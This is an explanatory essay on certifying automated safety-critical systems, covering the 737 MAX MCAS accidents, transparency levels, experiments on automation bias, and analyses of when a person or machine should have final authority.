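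A new version can build its own record faster for common harms than for rare ones. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 15 injury crashes at the human rate and three at Waymo's, so a release no better than the average human driver would probably stand out within a week. Showing that a release matches the human death rate would take well over a year of driving without a death, and the developers would almost certainly have changed the software by then.

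A record of safe behaviour is enough when the harm is common and visible and the machine stays in the conditions of its trials, but not for a first release, a move to new conditions or rare disasters. Showing that a stitching robot's leak rate is below 1% could take a few hundred operations, which is realistic for a clinical trial. Showing that it kills fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 operations without a death, all with the same software. Even an assessor who was already 90% confident that the robot was 100 times safer than that would need to see about 7,500 operations without a death.

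## What must users see, and does seeing it help them?

A certifier can learn from a crash record, but a pilot, driver or surgeon has to notice a system's bad decision in time to correct it. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to notice and correct errors by an automatic function that their manuals didn't mention. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

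### What the pilots of the 737 MAX were told

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later.

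Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, explains why pilots knew nothing about this. From March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew manual and the list of differences from earlier models. It reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews wouldn't encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. In JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international panel found that, as a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

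The safety assessment nevertheless depended on the pilots. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigators, lists four assumptions that Boeing made:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately act to relieve the force on the controls, for example by resetting the stabiliser.
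- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. According to KNKT, Boeing also followed guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds.

### The two accidents

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. At lift-off the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. By the end the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, well above the 75 pounds that regulations allow. All 189 people on board died.

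Another crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. It took them 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to work out that they should cut the electric power to the stabiliser and adjust it by hand. A third pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then reported three of the alerts to the maintenance engineers, but not the shaking column or the stabiliser, so the next crew didn't know what to expect.

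Pilots had more information by the time of the second accident. On 7 November 2018, an FAA emergency directive described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed crews to switch off the stabiliser's electric power and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches for this power and, according to the flight data, used them. But the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines remained at take-off thrust and the aircraft became increasingly difficult to control. The data suggest that the crew restored the power about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

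Investigators disagree about how much the second crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, lists the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* says the American investigators accept MCAS as a factor but also blame the crew's management of the flight and the airline's preparation. The French investigators agreed with the findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before it activated (BEA, 2023).

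### Two separate faults

The first fault was in the hazard analysis. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly and correctly, it classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That class didn't require the more detailed analyses that trace a hazard back to its causes, and KNKT believes these could have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating a failed sensor, so the test pilots didn't get the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. Boeing also considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each one.

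The second fault was a lack of transparency. Pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, and its behaviour didn't resemble the continuous stabiliser movement they had trained for. The certified design included a message telling the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on aircraft without an optional display. The flight recorder on the Lion Air aircraft stored the 21° difference from the take-off run onwards, but the cockpit screens didn't show it.

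Fixing one fault would not have fixed the other. A version of MCAS that compared both sensors would probably have prevented both accidents even if pilots had never heard of it. A full description in the manual would have left the hazard in place, although KNKT thinks it would have improved the crews' chances. The Ethiopian accident suggests that information about a procedure isn't enough when the crew is already fighting a badly trimmed aircraft. The omission is so hard to defend because Boeing relied on pilots as a safeguard in its assessment but withheld information they needed to act as one.

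Boeing's redesign addressed both faults. MCAS now stays inactive if the sensors differ by 5.5° or more, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The warning that the sensors disagree now works on every MAX. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser among the safety issues the agency reviewed before letting the aircraft fly again.

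The certification rules changed too. The US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rules for analysing failures in large aircraft. Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) traces that revision to recommendations from three accident investigations, so it isn't simply a response to the MAX.

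### Different people need different information

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 needed to know within seconds what was moving the plane's nose and what to do first. They had plenty of information, but most of it was about side effects of the failed sensor. The NTSB compared this with the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose crew couldn't connect a series of failure messages with the procedure they needed. It recommended displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

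Certifiers have months, and they need the assumptions behind the design and every change to it. Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6° to 2.5° during development but didn't update all the safety documents, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. Certifiers may also want to follow the decision process itself to verify the system. Investigators need a reliable record of inputs, commands and human actions, which the flight recorders provided. Maintenance engineers need a fault report that leads them to the right part.

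IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, builds on differences like these. It sets testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who worked on the standard, describe the levels for users in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency*. The examples below, which use the bowel-stitching robot, are invented.

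| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | The surgeon can't find out how the robot chooses a technique |
| 1 | Information on general principles, with example situations and the expected behaviour | A manual explains that the robot normally sews a single layer and stops if the bowel moves |
| 2 | Interactive training in which the user can rehearse | The surgeon practises on a simulated patient |
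| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | Asked why it stopped, the robot reports that the camera has lost sight of one edge |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | Asked about swollen bowel, the robot reports that it would still sew a single layer |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | A screen shows the next planned stitch and adds detail when the tissue looks unusual |

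For MCAS, the MAX pilots were at level 0 until the first accident. Level 4 would be especially useful in the stitching example, because the surgeon could discover before the operation, if she thought to ask, that the planner doesn't account for swelling. A level 3 explanation might arrive only after the robot had placed the stitches.

The levels are useful because a buyer or regulator can demand one and an assessor can check whether the product reaches it. But this check doesn't show whether the transparency helps people make better decisions, so researchers have to watch people use the system to find out. A continuous explanation at level 5 could even distract a pilot who has three seconds to act.

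### Experiments on plans and reasons

Some of the best evidence for transparency comes from military simulations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. The display showed the plans alone, the plans and the agent's reasons, or the plans, reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Every participant completed eight missions with each display, and the agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight. Participants chose the right plan more often as the display showed more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

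More information doesn't always help users. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues divided 60 participants into three groups that guided a simulated convoy. A route-planning agent gave good advice about two-thirds of the time. The group that saw the agent's reasons did better than the group that saw none, and showed less automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The third group, which saw additional details of the reasoning, did worse and showed more automation bias than the group that saw only the reasons.

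Letting people look inside a model can also make them worse at catching its mistakes. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what it would predict. But those who could see the workings were less able to notice and correct its large errors, apparently because they had too much to look at. This seriously weakens the idea that an interpretable model automatically makes its user a better supervisor. The case for interpretability in certification is largely unaffected, since an examiner has more time and a different task.

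### Experiments with doctors

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80% of the scans correctly, and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%.

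Explanations did little to prevent such errors in a larger experiment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without help they were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. Deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients over a certain age, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the images and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The images often highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, yet most clinicians didn't use this to reject the advice.

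The form of the explanation also matters. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues showed chest X-rays and AI advice to 220 physicians. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, and others saw a comparison with typical images from earlier patients. Marking the image made good advice more persuasive but did not protect physicians against bad advice. When the advice was right, physicians with marked images were correct in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for the other group. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

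### The combined evidence to 2023, and newer results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence had a clear effect on these results.

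Explanations may still help in some cases, because the finding averages over many tasks and could include both designs that help and designs that harm. Most of the systems were also much weaker than today's. The comparison with the better partner doesn't measure how many of the machine's mistakes people caught. A user who is right far less often than the machine can prevent a few disasters and still lower the combined score by cancelling good decisions.

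Newer experiments use language models, whose explanations are more fluent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

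Training alone doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either sound advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The trial was small, but its result is similar to those of the earlier medical studies.

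### Why an explanation can raise trust without exposing errors

An explanation is evidence that a decision is right only if it would look different when the decision is wrong. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time, so the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. It gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right decisions and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then change the odds to

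4 × 0.95/0.90 ≈ 4.2

This raises the probability that the decision is right from 80% to about 81%. A user who becomes much more confident after reading the explanation is making a mistake, even if the explanation accurately describes how the machine decided.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations increased people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The problem shrank when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence.

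Users may also reasonably skip checking an AI's answer if it takes almost as much effort as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Explanations that were hard to check helped less. A larger reward for a correct answer also made people less likely to accept a wrong one from the AI.

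The missing warning on the MAX would have met both conditions. It was supposed to appear only when the sensors disagreed, so seeing it would have been strong evidence of a fault, and pilots could have read it at a glance. A fluent explanation of why MCAS was lowering the nose would have been much less useful, because it would have been based on the same false reading.

### Designs that do better

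Displays can be designed to make users think before they accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people changed the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates. In one design, users made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they requested it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with displaying the suggestion and an explanation. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a display is safe.

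A surgical robot could use the same method before an irreversible step by asking the surgeon to point to the duct she would cut, then showing its own choice. If the two differ, that is a reason for both to stop. This would be impractical before every stitch and impossible in an emergency that leaves only seconds, so designers would have to reserve it for a few important decisions.

Showing uncertainty can help as well. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. This method also depends on the machine being less confident when it is wrong. MCAS received a precise number from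 a faulty sensor and had no basis for signaling uncertainty, which a comparison of the two sensors would have provided.

Fiazza and Fiorini's self-monitoring robot fits this evidence fairly well because it interrupts the surgeon when something may be wrong, and she then checks the patient instead of the robot's account of itself. But a surgeon who gets too many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

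### What a certifier could measure

If a safety case counts on people to catch a machine's wrong decisions, the certifier can ask the developer to test whether they do so in time. Typical users would work with the finished system in a simulator, and the testers would introduce errors without warning them. An error counts as caught only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until harm becomes unavoidable

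Pilots had little time to respond to MCAS. KNKT calculates that two full movements without correction would have put the stabiliser in its extreme nose-down position. At the speed KNKT gives, 0.81° in three seconds, each full movement of 2.5° took about nine seconds. With the five-second pause, a crew whose corrections had almost no effect could have had less than half a minute. The surviving Lion Air crew took 220 seconds to find the lasting solution, and had that long only because they kept countering MCAS. A simulator test with ordinary airline pilots, a failed sensor and the resulting alerts could have revealed this shortage of time before the aircraft entered service.

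The certifier should look at caught errors separately from overall accuracy. If a machine is right in a share *r* of cases, its users leave a share *p* of its right decisions alone, and they correct a share *c* of its wrong ones, the combined accuracy is

*r·p* + (1 − *r*)·*c*

Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time. With a plain display, users accept 90% of its right decisions and correct 60% of its wrong ones, for a combined accuracy of 88.5%. With a new display that adds persuasive explanations, they accept 96% of its right decisions but correct only 30% of its wrong ones. Combined accuracy rises to 92.7%, but the new display may well be worse if the machine's errors can kill.

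Such a test needs many planted errors. By the 3/*n* rule, users would have to catch all of about 60 planted errors in time to support a claim that they miss fewer than 5%. The errors should be spread over many users, because one person's results aren't independent. They should also be rare. In several of the experiments above, the machine was wrong in a third to a half of cases, which gives people reason to stay alert. A surgeon whose robot has been right 500 times in a row is likely to check less carefully, so a short test full of errors would overestimate how many she catches.

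If users miss too many errors, the developer can improve the display and repeat the test. If they still miss too many, the developer can't count users as a safeguard for that decision in the safety case and has to add one that doesn't depend on them, such as a second sensor.

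## Who should have the final say when person and machine disagree?

Users who notice a machine's mistake can correct it only if the design lets them. Aviation engineers follow a principle called human-centred automation, which holds that a person must always keep final authority over the machine. Only the person may decide when the machine takes over a task and when it gives the task back. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls the principle reasonable but disputes that it is always best.

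### The case for human final authority

Computers can fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or wrong data. If a computer has the final say, people have to watch it closely for mistakes, on top of their other work. Designers also can't foresee everything that may happen during a system's life. Inagaki (2005) notes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that operators in effect complete the design by adapting the system to unforeseen situations.

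Responsibility is another reason to give the person the final say. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) quotes the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. A driver can hardly do that if the car may reject her commands.

A crash at Nagoya in 1994 shows what can happen when a machine resists a person. The pilot of an Airbus A300-600R accidentally selected the autopilot's go-around mode, which aborts a landing and climbs. He still wanted to land, so he pushed the nose down without correctly cancelling the mode. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and countered it by moving the stabiliser further to raise the nose. He pushed harder, and the aircraft eventually stalled and crashed. Engineers later reprogrammed the autopilot to stop ignoring a pilot's manual input.

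The crash is stronger evidence against divided authority than against machine authority. The aircraft would probably have landed safely under the pilot alone and climbed away safely under the autopilot alone. It crashed because both could act and neither had to give way.

The main objection to permanent human authority is that people are least able to use it when they most need help. William Rouse, an early researcher in this field whom Inagaki quotes, observed in 1988 that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. In 1995, for example, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground warning by pulling up and applying maximum thrust. They had forgotten that the speed brakes were extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism could have prevented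 the crash by retracting the brakes, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting brakes and maximum thrust together. He suggests that operators could approve such life-saving actions in advance, so that the machine would act on human authority even without a command during the emergency.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force has gone further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

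Auto GCAS locates the aircraft from satellite and inertial navigation data and uses a digital terrain database to build a profile of the highest points ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that it also constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. If that path is about to touch the profile, the system takes control and starts the recovery. It gives a "pull-up" warning first and does not intervene if the pilot responds strongly enough. Asia Times reports that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft reaches a safe altitude.

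In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a failure rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions. By 2016 the Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s and credited it with four saves. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later counted 10 pilots and nine F-16s saved, according to Defence Blog. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

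The pilot formally has the final say because he can override Auto GCAS. But an unconscious pilot can't use the override, and one who hasn't noticed the ground has no reason to, so for those few seconds the machine has the actual authority. The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, with the pilot as the high-performance controller and the automatic recovery as the safe one. It works well because the machine decides a narrow question and intervenes only when the pilot has almost no time left to act.

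### The Überlingen collision

Airliners have a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) that leaves the flying to the crew. It interrogates nearby aircraft, determines whether one is a threat, and issues an advisory such as "climb". The crew should respond within five seconds, with 15 to 35 seconds left before the aircraft are closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

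On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend. The other crew's advisory was to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. International rules now require pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

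In 2005 Inagaki still wrote that a pilot could disregard a TCAS advisory when sure it was wrong, but he pointed out how risky this is. Each advisory is safe only if the other crew follows its own. If each crew complies 95% of the time, independently of the other, both comply in only about 90% of encounters. A pilot who overrides the machine for a sensible reason can therefore make the other aircraft's correct manoeuvre dangerous. TCAS occasionally issues unnecessary advisories, but following one usually does much less harm than breaking the coordination.

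### Dividing authority into four stages

TCAS and Auto GCAS divide the work between pilot and machine differently. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a framework for describing such differences, and Inagaki uses it. The framework separates gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, so designers can choose a degree of automation for each.

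| System | Gathers information | Analyses it | Selects the action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced ground proximity warning system | Machine | Machine | Crew, after a warning | Crew |
| TCAS | Machine | Machine | Machine advises a manoeuvre | Crew |
| Auto GCAS | Machine | Machine | Pilot, or the machine if the pilot doesn't respond | Pilot, or the machine if the pilot doesn't respond |

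A committee of the US National Research Council used this approach for air traffic control. It concluded that machines could and should do much of the gathering and analysis of information, but that human controllers should make the decisions, with an exception for some decision aids then in development. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim. They describe automation that adapts to a controller's workload as a way to manage changing demand while preserving the controller's authority.

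Keeping the third stage for a person doesn't guarantee that she has real authority, because the first two stages determine what she knows. If an engine catches fire during take-off, for example, the aircraft may suppress the fire bell until it has climbed to 400 feet, so that the alarm doesn't distract the crew at a critical moment. This is probably wise, but it means the designers have already decided what the pilots may take into account.

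Sheridan had earlier developed a ten-step scale for the last two stages. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. Level 5 is the highest level at which the person has final authority in the strict sense. Inagaki and two colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces its action and then immediately carries it out, to reduce surprise.

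The best level of automation depends partly on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a ruptured tube in a nuclear power plant. The expected time to complete the emergency steps was shortest at level 6, but the operators' mental workload was lowest at level 7.

### Should the machine warn or act?

Inagaki and Sheridan compare a car that warns its driver with one that brakes by itself, allowing for mistakes by the computer. Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, *n* the probability that it correctly detects that the driver isn't braking, and *r* the probability that she responds properly to a warning. If the driver has failed to brake in a dangerous situation, the probability of preventing an accident is

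*d·n·r* with a warning, and *d·n* with automatic braking.

Automatic braking is never worse than a warning on this measure. With invented figures of 95% for *d*, 99% for *n* and 70% for *r*, a warning prevents about 66% of the accidents and automatic braking about 94%.

False alarms are a drawback of automatic braking. If *f* is the probability that the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, both designs intervene needlessly with probability *f·n* when the driver isn't braking. A needless warning is annoying, but needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Suppose that, out of a million situations in which the driver isn't braking, 1,000 are dangerous. With the figures above, automatic braking prevents 282 more accidents than a warning. If *f* is one in 1,000, it also brakes needlessly about 990 times. If we ignore the annoyance of false warnings, automatic braking is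 better as long as a needless stop does less than about 28% of the harm of an accident. If *f* is one in ten, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

Timing can shift this balance towards the machine. The computer raises fewer false alarms if it waits and collects more data, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking can wait longer because it doesn't depend on a driver reacting. Auto GCAS benefits in the same way by waiting until the last instant.

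Drivers also care what kind of decision the machine overrides. Inagaki and two colleagues tested drivers in a simulator whose computer never made an error. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked the steering when they tried to change lanes in front of a faster car, although this system prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

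One compromise is a soft override, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver turn it by pushing harder. This prevents fewer accidents than blocking the steering completely, because some drivers will force a bad lane change. But it also lets the driver complete a good lane change if the computer is wrong to resist it.

### A decision with seconds left

Inagaki's best-known example is an engine failure while an airliner is accelerating down the runway. The crew should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and otherwise continue the take-off. This rule is hard to apply because the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, assess the situation, decide and begin to stop. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

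Inagaki calculated the expected loss under each arrangement, given that an alert has sounded. The following version is much simpler than his, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the computer stops the aircraft at every alert below V1. Its only mistakes are needless stops after false alerts. If the alert is genuine with probability *q* and a needless stop costs *N*, its expected loss is

(1 − *q*)·*N*

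The pilot can recognise a false alert if she has time. With probability *h* she hesitates and starts braking only after V1, when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. If this costs *D*, her expected loss is

*h·D*

The computer should have authority when *h·D* is greater than (1 − *q*)·*N*. Suppose a needless stop does 5 units of harm and a late one does 100.

| Time left before V1 | Probability that the pilot is too late (*h*) | Pilot's expected loss | Computer's expected loss if 90% of alerts are genuine | Computer's expected loss if 50% are genuine |
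|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 seconds | 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 second | 20% | 20 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With eight seconds left, the pilot should decide, because she has time to check the alert. With one second left, the computer should decide, even if half its alerts are false. At three seconds, who should decide depends on how reliable the alert is. A needless stop is more dangerous at high speed, but even if it did four times as much harm in the last second, the computer's expected loss would be at most 10, half the pilot's.

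Inagaki's full analysis gives the same pattern. The pilot must have authority well below V1, and the computer must have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those points, who should have authority depends on the situation. The pilot's advantage is that she can investigate, and she loses it as time runs out, even though neither her abilities nor the computer's change during those few seconds.

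He also looked for a way to leave the pilot in charge throughout. This would require a different display, because "engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can misinterpret it. A display that reads "Go" or "Abort" removes the need for interpretation. But in later experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did.

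The proof depends on its assumptions, and *h* is especially hard to measure for a rare emergency. Shifting authority is also hazardous because a pilot who doesn't know that the computer has taken over may fight it, as at Nagoya. A fixed boundary, such as a speed shown on the display, would be safer than one the computer sets by estimating whether the pilot is hesitating.

### What happens to effort when the machine decides

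Inagaki's calculation assumes that the pilot is trying her best. Athey and colleagues ask how giving authority to an AI changes the effort people make. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model so that a principal has an AI that works on her behalf. In a hospital, the principal could be the management and the human agent a surgeon. Management decides whether the surgeon or the AI has the final say over treatment plans, and the model has these terms:

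- *B* is management's payoff from its preferred plan, and *b* is the surgeon's payoff from hers.
- *α* is the fraction of *B* that management gets from the surgeon's preferred plan, and *β* is the fraction of *b* that the surgeon gets from management's. Both are greater than 0 and at most 1.
- *E* is the probability that the AI finds out what the plans are worth.
- *e* is the probability that the surgeon finds out, which she chooses through her effort. The effort costs her *g*(*e*), which rises more and more steeply.

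If neither finds out, they choose a neutral option worth 0 to both. Under the surgeon's authority, she chooses her own favourite if she is informed and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. The payoffs are

Management: *e·α·B* + (1 − *e*)·*E·B*

Surgeon: *e·b* + (1 − *e*)·*E·β·b* − *g*(*e*)

Under the AI's authority, management's favourite prevails whenever the AI is informed. The surgeon's favourite matters only when the AI isn't:

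Management: *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*

Surgeon: *E·β·b* + (1 − *E*)·*e·b* − *g*(*e*)

The surgeon increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains her. Writing *g*′ for the marginal cost of effort, this happens where

*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *βE*)·*b* if she has authority, and *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)·*b* if the AI has it.

Because *β* is at most 1, she tries at least as hard when she has authority. She also tries less hard under either arrangement as the AI improves. If *e*ₕ and *e*ₐ are her effort under her own authority and the AI's, comparing management's payoffs shows that the AI should have authority when

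(1 − *E*)·*α·e*ₐ ≥ (*α* − *E*)·*e*ₕ

This always holds once *E* reaches *α*. Below that, management has to weigh the AI's better-aligned choices against the surgeon's lost effort.

In a special case, *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2 (a cost exponent *γ* of 1 in the paper's notation) and *B* = *b* = 1. Under AI authority, the surgeon's effort is then 1 − *E*, and management's payoff is

*E* + (1 − *E*)²·*α*

The table uses *α* = 0.9, so the surgeon's preferences are close to management's. The last two columns also use *β* = 0.5. They come directly from the payoffs above, because the working paper's condition for this type of cost function appears to contain a misprint.

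| AI's chance of finding out (*E*) | Surgeon's effort, AI authority | Management's payoff, AI authority | Surgeon's effort, her authority | Management's payoff, her authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

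If an AI that finds the answer 44% of the time has the final say, management's payoff falls from 0.90 to about 0.72. The payoff would have risen to 0.94 if the surgeon had kept trying as hard as before. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time for management to do as well as it did without one. The loss is smaller when the surgeon has the final say, and with these numbers she should keep that authority until *E* reaches 0.875.

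This result depends on the surgeon preferring her own favourite to management's. If *β* is 1, she is equally happy with either, her effort is the same under both arrangements, and the AI should have authority whenever *E* is above zero.

In the model, management may also prefer a less reliable AI than it could buy, or even one biased towards plans the surgeon dislikes, because either makes her try harder. This would be indefensible as a safety measure, since patients would suffer from the worse advice. Requiring the surgeon to record her own plan before seeing the AI's would be a better way to maintain her effort.

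### Authority doesn't guarantee checking

The model leaves out much that matters in an operating room. It has no time limit and assumes everyone knows how good the AI is. The surgeon works harder only to get her preferred plan, not out of professional duty or fear of harming a patient. In the basic version, the AI either knows the answer or makes no recommendation. In an extension, it can recommend a worse plan, but the surgeon never checks a recommendation before accepting it. The model therefore doesn't cover a machine like MCAS, which was wrong and kept acting.

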